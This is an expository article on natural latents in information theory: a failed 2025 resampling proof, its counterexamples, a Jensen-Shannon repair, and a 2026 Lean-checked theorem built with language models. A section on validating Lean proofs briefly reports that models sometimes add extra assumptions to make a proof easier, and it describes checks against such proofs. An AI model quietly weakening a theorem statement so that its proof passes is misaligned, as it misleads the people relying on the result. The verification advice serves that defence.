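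The second half looks for a latent that is at least as good as Λ′ and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other latent can lower one of its three errors without raising another. Wentworth and Lorell argued that the values of such a latent fall into groups that we can merge without raising any of the errors, and that X2 determines the group. Pareto-optimal latents don't have this structure in general. The argument needs the exact zero that resampling provides, so the proof depended on resampling raising the errors on the other conditions only slightly.

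Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed a bound on that damage. If both stochastic redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, and every combination of values has positive probability, then I(Λ′;X2|X1) is at most 9ε. The proof went as follows:

1. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise a fixed symbol that carries no information. This multiplies every redundancy error by exactly p. A counterexample with large errors would therefore give one with errors as small as we like, and it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
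2. For tiny errors, replace each KL divergence by 2H², twice the squared Hellinger distance.
3. H obeys the triangle inequality. The path from P(Λ|x2) to P(Λ′|x1) has three legs, each at most √(ε/2) on average, so its length is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling gives 9ε.

Gillen commented soon after publication that the first step felt "like magic" and made him suspicious. The first and third steps are correct, but the second fails because it requires a kind of smallness that the first doesn't produce.

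### The term that doesn't vanish

For a single outcome, let u = 1 − √(Q/P). Its contribution to D(P‖Q) is

−2P ln(1 − u) = P(2u + u² + ⅔u³ + …).

The first two terms sum to exactly 2H² over all outcomes, because P and Q each sum to 1. The proof discards the remaining terms, which is safe if u is small, meaning Q/P is close to 1. But shrinking the latent multiplies P and Q by the same p, so it doesn't change Q/P or u.

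In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen illustrated this with two coins that land heads with probabilities zp and zq. As z goes to zero, the coins become nearly identical, but u for heads depends only on q/p. Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, so the cubic term vanishes anyway. But the quadratic term vanishes at the same rate, so the cubic term remains a fixed fraction of it. If heads has probability z under P and z/4 under Q, then for small z the divergence is about 0.636z nats and 2H² is about 0.5z. With z/10,000 in place of z/4, the figures are 8.21z and 1.96z, so 2H² is too low by a factor of about 4, however small z is.

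It is quicker to check the ratio of KL to H². Shrinking multiplies both by exactly p, so the ratio never changes. On a plot of the joint range, the pair moves in a straight line towards the origin. The textbook result that KL behaves like chi-squared locally doesn't help, because it requires P itself to approach Q.

The proof fails only in the conversion back to KL. The third step on its own still proves that resampling preserves redundancy with a factor of 9 when we measure the errors by squared Hellinger distance.

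### The counterexample

Gillen and Harwood found the flaw after about 20 hours with the bounty proof, then spent several days checking it. They had been looking for numerical support for a smaller constant than 9, and instead found a distribution for which the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old ones. With Lorell's help they strengthened it. In one version all three variables are bits, c is tiny and b = 10c:

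| X1, X2 | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | almost 1/2 | c |
| 0, 1 | c | c |
| 1, 0 | rb | b |

As c goes to zero, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the two old ones tends to 5(r + 1)/11. Since r can be as large as we like, no constant can replace the 9.

The problem is in the last row, where Λ is nearly always 0 when r is large. Someone who sees only X2 = 0 thinks Λ is a fair coin, which is an error of about one bit. Resampling then makes Λ′ an actual fair coin in that row. Someone who sees only X1 = 1 is almost certain that Λ′ is 0, but half the time it is 1. That surprise is the logarithm of one over a tiny probability, which has no upper limit.

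But a logarithm grows slowly. When Wentworth and Lorell tried r = 20 million with b = 10⁻⁹⁰, the ratio was about 137, while its limit for that r is about 9 million.

In this example Λ is a poor mediator, but resampling is also unsafe for latents that meet all three conditions. Let (X1,X2) be (0,0) with probability s, (1,0) with probability s, and (1,1) otherwise, and let Λ be a copy of X1. The copy mediates exactly and X1 determines it. Its only error comes from the case X2 = 0, which has probability 2s and leaves X1 a fair coin flip, so the error is 2s bits. After resampling from X2, the error I(Λ′;X2|X1) is about (s/2) log₂(2e/s) − s bits.

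| s | Error before, in bits | Error after, in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 1.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 75 |

The ratio passes 9 when s is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The theorem assumed that every combination has positive probability, but we can give the missing combinations a negligible probability, which by continuity barely changes the errors. Resampling from X1 would not cause a problem here. We can make both directions fail at once by taking two independent copies of the example and swapping the observables in one of them.

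None of this refutes the conjecture behind the bounty. The copy latent is deterministic, with an error of 2s, so a good deterministic latent exists, but resampling is a bad way to look for one. At the time, however, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

### Probabilities with 90 zeros

Before publishing, Wentworth and Lorell had searched numerically for the worst case. The largest ratio of the new error to the sum of the old redundancy errors appeared to be about 4, and about 1 if the sum also included the mediation error. The copy latent gives 1.8 for the second ratio at s = 0.01, so the search had missed even fairly mild cases. They had also seen apparent counterexamples like Gillen and Harwood's, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had attributed them to numerical error.

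That guess was reasonable. Standard floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 10⁻⁹¹ to one half gets one half. A KL divergence is also a sum of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, and the rounding errors can be larger than the result. Gillen was convinced of the same explanation and spent a full day looking for the error in code that used numpy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays.

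Sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics that can evaluate a formula to as many digits as the user requests, settled the matter. But according to Gillen, it occasionally lost precision without warning, which caused serious errors in the computed divergences a couple of times, and the pair eventually switched to Mathematica. Sympy's documentation, *Numerical evaluation*, describes a setting, strict=True, that raises an error when a result is less accurate than requested. It is unclear whether this setting would have caught the bug, but it is a sensible default for anyone testing an inequality on rare events. Another way to catch such errors is to find an example simple enough to work out by hand, as with the copy latent.

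### The repair, line by line

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 31 October 2025) keeps the three-leg path but switches to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose square root, written d below, obeys the triangle inequality exactly. The new theorem also covers mediation.

Lorell resamples from X1. Here the labels are the other way round, so that Λ′ still comes from X2. The proof compares five distributions with the true one, P:

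| Name | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | P(x) P(λ\|x1) | X1 alone predicts Λ |
| P₂ | P(x) P(λ\|x2) | X2 alone predicts Λ; also the observables with Λ′ |
| P₂₁ | P(x) Σ P(x2′\|x1) P(λ\|x2′) | X1 alone predicts Λ′ |
| M | P(λ) P(x1\|λ) P(x2\|λ) | Λ mediates |
| M′ | P₂(λ) P₂(x1\|λ) P₂(x2\|λ) | Λ′ mediates |

The old errors are ε₁ = JS(P,P₁), ε₂ = JS(P,P₂) and ε_med = JS(P,M). The redundancy error of Λ′ on X2 is zero by construction. The joint distribution of the observables and Λ′ is P₂, so the other two new errors are the divergences from P₂ to P₂₁ and to M′.

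1. **d(P₁,P₂₁) ≤ √ε₂, by joint convexity.** For a given x1, P₁ predicts the latent with the average of P(λ|x1,x2) over x2, and P₂₁ predicts it with the average of P(λ|x2), using the same weights. The divergence between two averages is at most the average divergence, which is ε₂.
2. **d(P₂,P₁) ≤ √ε₁ + √ε₂, by the triangle and Minkowski inequalities.** For each x, the distance from P(λ|x2) to P(λ|x1) is at most the distance through P(λ|x1,x2). Minkowski's inequality says that the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, which turns this into a statement about averages.
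3. **d(P₂,P₂₁) ≤ √ε₁ + 2√ε₂, by the triangle inequality.** Go from P₂ to P₁ and then to P₂₁.
4. **d(M,M′) ≤ √ε₂, by data processing.** M and M′ have the same distribution of λ, and of x2 given λ. They differ only in x1 given λ, so their divergence equals the one we get from P₁ and P₂₁ after discarding X2. Discarding a variable can't increase a divergence, so line 1 applies.
5. **d(P₂,M′) ≤ 2√ε₂ + √ε_med, by the triangle inequality.** Go from P₂ to P, then to M, then to M′.

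Squaring lines 3 and 5 gives the theorem:

- new redundancy error on X1 ≤ (√ε₁ + 2√ε₂)²
- new mediation error ≤ (2√ε₂ + √ε_med)²

If all three old errors are 0.01, each square root is 0.1 and both bounds are 0.3², or 0.09. Lorell also uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to get a simpler bound of five times the sum of the old errors, which is 0.15 here.

Line 2 can be shorter. Since d is also a metric on joint distributions, the triangle inequality gives d(P₂,P₁) ≤ d(P₂,P) + d(P,P₁) without Minkowski's inequality. The statement of Lemma 2 in the original has the wrong distribution, R instead of S, but the proof is correct.

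In the copy example, resampling slightly reduces the Jensen-Shannon error, from about 0.43s nats to 0.39s, however small s is. A surprising event can add an unlimited number of bits to the KL divergence, but it can add at most a constant times its own probability to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The theorem also applies to KL errors, because the comparisons in Polyanskiy and Wu's chapter 7 imply that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2 times KL in nats. So KL errors of at most ε give new Jensen-Shannon errors of at most 9 ln 2 · ε, or about 6.2ε. We can't convert the result back to KL. Lorell's theorem repairs only the resampling half of the August proof, and the other half works with KL errors.

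### Is KL the right error?

Lorell was not sure that changing the divergence was legitimate. Nearly all of the earlier work had used KL by default, and Jensen-Shannon looked somewhat ad hoc. One argument for Jensen-Shannon was that it measures how much a sample reveals about which distribution it came from.

Some commenters on Lorell's post defended KL. One argued that it measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one, so it should be asymmetric, and that anyone who wants symmetry has probably picked the wrong tool. Another asked what this could mean for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. A third replied that the theory is about concepts that many different minds would arrive at, and that minds should prefer models with low KL because KL measures how much worse compression and prediction are with the wrong distribution.

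That last argument seems to me the strongest case for KL, but it doesn't settle which distribution to average over. This choice is crucial to the failed theorem, because its assumptions average over the original latent while its conclusion averages over the resampled one. As one commenter pointed out, an event can be rare under the first distribution and much more common under the second, so a small KL error under the first doesn't guarantee a small error under the second. In the copy example, X1 = 1 never occurs with Λ = 0, but after resampling, X1 = 1 and Λ′ = 0 occur together with probability s/2.

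Before Lorell's repair, Wentworth and Lorell considered a different error, which sums out the latent and compares only the predictions about the observables. Readers of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* objected that this error makes the redundancy conditions trivial, since P(x)P(λ|x2) always sums to P(x) over λ, and can hide a failure of mediation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Λ record whether they match. Given Λ, each bit determines the other, so the mediation error is one bit. But M summed over Λ is uniform over the four pairs, as P is, so the proposed error is zero.

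Gillen doubted that the theory needed a new measure of error. In a week of partly manual searching for counterexamples to the main conjecture, the best deterministic error had always been within a factor of 2 of the best stochastic error.

### Two redundancy conditions in a row

KL does support a weaker result. If we impose the two redundancy factorizations on P one after the other, the errors add:

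D(P‖P₂₁) ≤ D(P‖P₁) + D(P‖P₂).

Wentworth and Lorell found the proof after some back and forth with a language model, and it needs only chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas. P₁ and P₂₁ both predict the latent from x1, so the logarithm of their ratio depends only on x1 and λ. That pair has the same distribution under P as under P₁, which gives an exact equation:

D(P‖P₂₁) = D(P‖P₁) + D(P₁‖P₂₁).

The last term is at most D(P‖P₂) by the log-sum inequality. This is line 1 of Lorell's proof, with KL in place of Jensen-Shannon.

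For the copy latent, D(P‖P₁) is zero and D(P‖P₂) is 2s bits, so the bound is 2s. The true value of D(P‖P₂₁) is about 1.72s. The failed theorem needed a bound on D(P₂‖P₂₁), which has the resampled distribution on the left. In this example, the ratio of D(P₂‖P₂₁) to s has no limit.

Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a general rule of this kind that would let one impose any two diagrams in turn and add their errors. Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples to the rule for arbitrary diagrams. The general rule would follow from a metric that agreed with the KL error at P and in which imposing a diagram never moved two distributions further apart. Nobody in the discussion found such a metric.

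### How far apart the two kinds of latent can be

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conjecture part time and reported their results in January 2026, in their post under the names Alfred and Jeremy. For a given distribution over two binary observables, they searched numerically for the best deterministic latent and the best stochastic latent, then compared the sums of the three errors. The best deterministic sum was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic sum.

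The worst case is a fair bit and a noisy copy of it, like the pair Alice and Bob observe, except that the bits differ about 11% of the time. At that noise level, a copy latent and a constant latent each have a total error of half a bit. A stochastic latent can do better. When the bits agree, it takes their common value about 95% of the time, and when they differ, it is a coin flip. Its mediation error is about 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is about 0.10, for a total of 0.275.

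This is nearly proved for fair bits. Gillen and Harwood assumed that the latent follows the same pattern as the numerical optimum. That left one free parameter, which they solved for in Mathematica as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They then showed that any small change to this latent increases the total error, but they did not rule out a better latent far from it.

For observables with three values each, an outer search looked for bad distributions while an inner search looked for the best latents for each one. The largest credible ratios clustered around 1.79, and the few higher ones appeared because the inner search had stopped at a poor local optimum. The search fell slightly short of the true maximum, which is at least the 1.82 already known for two-valued observables, since a three-valued variable can give its third value zero probability. Gillen and Harwood warn that local optima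 become a much bigger problem as the number of values grows. The study is decent evidence for the conjecture on small observables, but it gives little evidence about whether the ratio keeps rising with their size.

They also tried to prove the conjecture through inequalities. They tried to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1), which would have been enough because a constant or a copy always achieves that minimum. They assumed the opposite but found no contradiction among the three conditions. The earlier example of two strings that share half their bits rules this approach out.

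Another attempt started from the fact that a stochastic latent on finite sets is a random mixture of deterministic ones. Convexity gives only an upper bound on the redundancy error of a mixture, but the conjecture needs a lower bound. Reverse Jensen inequalities give a lower bound, but with a factor that goes to infinity as the smallest probabilities go to zero.

No reverse inequality could have worked on the redundancy errors alone. Mixing a copy with its negation by an unrecorded coin flip, as in the earlier example, produces pure noise, which has no redundancy error even if both parts do. The mixing increases only the mediation error, so any proof along these lines has to treat the three errors together. Gillen and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two, and a new proof appeared seven months later.

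## Computer-checked bounds in 2026

On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. He had spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. A note at the top of the failed 2025 proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now points to the new one.

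### The theorem

Let X1 and X2 be any two random variables with finitely many values. By Lorell's theorem there is a function Γ of X1 and X2 such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)].

The left side is the sum of the deterministic errors of Γ, and the bracket is the sum of the stochastic errors of Λ. The constant C is the same for all distributions, however many values the observables have.

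A reader of the 2025 post suggested the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. You can't tell the exact temperature from either sign, so the temperature can be a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. The theorem guarantees a coarser variable that either sign nearly determines, such as whether the room is cold enough for both. Another reader pointed out that the example only works if the two signs appear at about the same temperature.

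Wentworth and Lorell wanted to use such a theorem in the search for deterministic natural latents. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to find in data, because the three stochastic conditions together mean that each of three variables mediates between the other two. Anyone who finds such a triple can now look for the corresponding deterministic latent.

### How small the constant can be

Lorell's first proof had C = 1771, and he did not try to explain where that number came from. Readers using language models soon lowered it to 698, then 517, then 96. Alexis Olson then combined several people's work into a single Lean proof with C below 7. Another Lean proof gives a factor of 2 when the problem is restricted to binary variables.

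The noisy copy described earlier showed that C must be at least about 1.82, and Lorell's tests kept giving 1.838. Other contributors raised the lower bound to 1.948 and then 1.96. An explicit distribution built on a circle of 30 points later proved that C is greater than 2. Instead of Lean, that proof uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed upper and lower limits on every number. It disproves Gillen's guess that a factor of 2 would always be enough. His searches had covered only small observables. The best constant is between 2 and 7.

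The difference matters for the coin of unknown bias. For two batches of n flips, the half-bit redundancy errors calculated earlier give the bias a total error of 1 bit. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most C bits. But a constant latent has a total error equal to the mutual information between the batches, which is about ½ log₂ n − 1.1 bits for a uniform prior, so the guarantee is useful only when this exceeds C.

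| C | Flips per batch before the guarantee beats a constant latent |
|---|---|
| 1771 | about 10¹⁰⁶⁷ |
| 96 | about 10⁵⁸ |
| 7 | about 76,000 |
| 2 (no longer possible in general) | fewer than 100 |

A large constant matters less when the errors are tiny. If the stochastic errors add up to 10⁻⁹ bits, even a constant of 1771 gives a deterministic latent with a total error below two millionths of a bit.

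### Why the theorem adds the errors

One commenter disliked the sum and wanted a stronger theorem, in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ and only the redundancy errors may grow. Another reader posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5, a language model.

Take a fair bit X1 and its noisy copy X2, which differ with probability q. The latent Λ shows X1 with probability t and is otherwise blank. Its errors are

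- I(X1;X2|Λ) = (1 − t)·I(X1;X2), since the observables are still dependent when Λ is blank;
- I(Λ;X1|X2) = t·h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q;
- I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0.

A constant Γ has a mediation error of I(X1;X2), which is too much for any t above zero. Any other Γ gives different labels to at least two of the four pairs (x1,x2). The pairs form a two-by-two grid, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. If the two cells in a row have different labels, Γ has h(q) bits of entropy given that value of X1. Each row has probability 1/2, so this adds h(q)/2 to H(Γ|X1). Columns add to H(Γ|X2) in the same way. The four cells form a ring in which neighbors share a row or a column, and labels that are not all the same must change at least twice around the ring. The redundancy errors of Γ therefore add up to at least h(q), and a copy of X1 achieves this.

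The ratio of the redundancy errors is h(q)/(t·h(q)) = 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0. With q = 0.1 and t = 0.01, the best allowed Γ has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, a hundred times the 0.0047 bits for Λ. But all three errors sum to 0.469 bits for the copy and 0.530 for Λ, so the deterministic latent is better by that measure.

The counterexample works only if no increase in mediation error is allowed. If the mediation error may rise by a fixed amount η, a constant qualifies when t is at most η/I(X1;X2). If the mediation error may double, a constant qualifies up to t = 1/2, and beyond that the ratio 1/t is less than 2. The counterexample arises from convexity, since a stochastic latent can mix a copy with a constant, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other.

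The model also proposed a stronger statement, which might be true, that puts a weight w on the mediation error on both sides. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. It implies a bound with constant C·max(w, 1/w) for any other weight, so the part still to be proved is that a single constant works for every w.

### Checking that Lean proved the right thing

Lean can check a proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference warns. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, along with deliberate attempts to deceive, and describes increasingly strict checks.

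One of the simpler checks is to list the axioms a theorem depends on. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three: propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. An unfinished step adds sorryAx to the list, and any axiom the author added appears there too. When a model rebuilt the 698 proof from a clean copy, the list contained only the standard three. The rebuild also showed that the 698 constant belongs to a separate theorem and that the project's main theorem still had 1771, so it helps to check which theorem contains an advertised constant.

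The best evidence for Lorell's theorem came from a reader who had written the conjecture in Lean, without using AI, before the proof appeared. The reader connected this version to Lorell's proof with a little code that translates between the two sets of definitions. An error in Lorell's definitions would have gone unnoticed only if the reader's definitions had a matching error.

The same reader ran the result through a program called comparator. Its documentation, *Comparator*, describes a trusted "challenge" file that contains the statement with no proof and a "solution" file from someone who may not be trustworthy. The program builds the solution in a sandbox, confirms that the statement and every definition it depends on match the challenge, checks the axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel. It can also use a second, independently written kernel.

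All of this depends on the challenge file. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant called it an easy trap to generate that file automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI. Leaving part of the statement blank is also risky. If a challenge asks for the best constant C and lets the solver define it, the solver could define C as "the smallest constant that works" and prove a theorem about it without giving a number. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, on any definition the solver fills in.

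Extra assumptions are another danger. The reader with the independent version had seen models add them to make a proof easier. For example, assuming that every pair of values has positive probability excludes every exact natural latent between dependent observables, even though the assumption looks harmless.

A person can also read a statement carefully and still miss something. A contributor who worked mainly with GPT-5.6 extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The contributor had looked over the definitions and was happy with them, but then realized that the result covered only weak redundancy, where the observables still determine the latent after any one is removed. The intended condition was that each observable alone determines the latent. A later version covers both conditions and everything in between.

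### Programs that prove entropy inequalities

Raymond Yeung and Ying-On Yan's program ITIP proves many entropy inequalities automatically, without Lean or a language model. *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results* (Li, 2021) explains the method. With n variables there are 2ⁿ − 1 joint entropies, one for each non-empty set of variables. To test whether an expression in these entropies is always at least zero, the program treats them as unknown numbers that must obey Shannon's inequalities and uses linear programming to find the expression's lowest value. If that value is not negative, the inequality is true.

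The mediator theorem has four variables, X1, X2, M and R, so there are 15 joint entropies and 28 basic inequalities. To confirm it, enter

I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2) − H(R|M) ≥ 0.

The lowest possible value is zero, so the theorem holds. The solver's multipliers also show which basic inequalities to add up, and here they give an exact formula for the left side:

I(R;M|X1) + I(R;M|X2) + I(X1;X2|M,R) + H(R|X1,X2,M).

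None of these four terms can be negative. You can check the formula by writing both expressions in joint entropies and cancelling terms. The formula is more useful than the inequality because it shows where the bound is loose. In Alice and Bob's example, the bound was 0.469 bits and the true value was 0.298. The whole difference of 0.171 bits comes from I(R;M|X2), the information that Bob's bit adds about Alice's once X2 is known. The short post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves Wentworth and Lorell's theorem by hand, using entropies instead of diagrams.

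These programs use linear programming, which can introduce numerical errors, so *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination* (Yeung and Gao, 2024) uses symbolic computation instead. Another version, AITIP, writes out a proof, or suggests a counterexample if the inequality doesn't follow from Shannon's.

Every true inequality in at most three variables, with no side conditions, is a combination of Shannon's inequalities, as Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2011) note in *Non-Shannon Information Inequalities in Four Random Variables*. So if ITIP rejects such an inequality about X1, X2 and Λ alone, the inequality is false. A rejected inequality that includes a fourth variable might still be true.

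### Why Lorell's theorem was out of reach for them

ITIP tests statements about all choices of a given set of variables. Lorell's theorem is about the existence of a new variable, Γ, and no single inequality between the entropies of X1, X2 and Λ expresses this.

Li's program PSITIP can prove some existence claims. Its basic method is to try each combination of the given variables as the new variable and use linear programming to check whether one works. This is enough for many theorems about communication networks, where the new variable is often a combination of messages already in the problem. PSITIP proved 32 of the 56 theorems in the first 14 chapters of a standard textbook on the subject.

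For Lorell's theorem, the method would try eight candidates: a constant, X1, X2, Λ, the three pairs and all three together. All of them can fail. In the earlier example of two strings that share half of their 2k bits, let Λ be the shared half followed by k bits of unrelated noise. Every stochastic error of Λ is zero. The candidates do much worse:

| Candidate for Γ | Sum of deterministic errors |
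|---|---|
| Constant | k |
| X1 or X2 | k |
| Λ | 2k |
| X1 and X2 together | 2k |
| Any combination of Λ with an observable | at least 3k |

The right Γ is the shared half. It is a function of X1, but no bundle of the given variables equals it, because bundling can only add information, and obtaining Γ requires removing some.

Li also describes how to give the program extra facts about existence, such as the copy lemma. By this lemma, one can always add a new copy of a variable that is independent of the rest given some chosen variable. But no program can settle every claim of this kind, because even without new variables, it is undecidable whether one set of entropy inequalities implies another.

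Readers new to these tools can start with *Machine-Proving of Entropy Inequalities*, an expository article on ITIP, AITIP and PSITIP. According to *Python Symbolic Information Theoretic Inequality Prover*, PSITIP also searches numerically over distributions, so it can help find counterexamples as well as proofs.

### The mathematics inside the proof

The model that checked the 698 proof listed its main tools, and two of them are missing from chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas.

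The maximal correlation of X1 and X2 is the largest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. For a fair bit and a copy that differs 10% of the time, it is 0.8. On finite sets, it equals 1 exactly when the Gács-Körner common information is positive. A little noise can reduce the common information to zero, but it lowers the maximal correlation only slightly. If the bits differ 0.1% of the time, the maximal correlation is 0.998.

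Maximal correlation doesn't measure how much information the observables share. If both reveal whether a one-in-a-million event happened and are otherwise independent, their maximal correlation is 1, but they share about 0.00002 bits.

Hölder's inequality bounds a sum of products:

Σ |aᵢbᵢ| ≤ (Σ |aᵢ|^p)^(1/p) · (Σ |bᵢ|^r)^(1/r), where 1/p + 1/r = 1 and p, r > 1.

With p = r = 2, the inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. It suits a bilinear form such as Σ P(x1,x2)f(x1)g(x2), which is also on the model's list, because it separates the part that depends on f from the part that depends on g.

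Section 33.4 of Polyanskiy and Wu covers the maximal correlation, whose square is the strong data processing factor for chi-squared under one fixed distribution. Yu and Tan's survey of common information goes further. The first chapter of Kreyszig's functional analysis book, which Kosoy already assigns, has a proof of Hölder's inequality for sums. J. Michael Steele's *The Cauchy-Schwarz Master Class* (2004) has a chapter on the inequality, with exercises.

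### What a machine-found proof leaves to the reader

Lorell declined to write out the first proof in prose, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company". A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow it. But someone still had to decide what to prove, and most of the trouble since August has been over whether to add the errors, which kind of redundancy to require, and which constant a given theorem really has. Making these decisions requires knowing the definitions and a few small examples well enough to test any new claim against them. Together, the noisy copy and the half-shared strings refute a surprising number of plausible conjectures. For Lean, the 2026 university lecture *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* treats translating a statement and finding its proof as separate jobs.

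A learner also needs a way to tell whether a proof attempt is making progress. Another commenter spent about two weeks pushing a model, Claude Fable, to prove the same theorem, and got an apparent proof of a similar result with a large constant. After another week of formalizing, the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the commenter gave up, unable to tell how much of the argument was valid.

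Lorell wanted first to reduce the constant to between 2 and 5, and then to find a proof that people can follow. One contributor expected a smaller constant to come with a clearer proof, because if the true constant is about 2, a proof that gets 500 probably works by mechanisms that have little to do with the problem's structure. Another commenter promised to spend as long as it took to understand the proof once someone had a small constant. The contributor who extended the theorem to more observables didn't think the work was especially important to the wider research program, and had continued mostly because it was a good challenge.

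Lorell would also very much like a constructive proof. On finite sets, we can in principle find Γ by trying every way of grouping the pairs (x1,x2) and keeping the best. But the number of groupings grows quickly, from 15 for two bits to more than 10 billion for two variables with four values each. So for observables of any realistic size, the theorem guarantees a good latent but doesn't give a practical way to find it.
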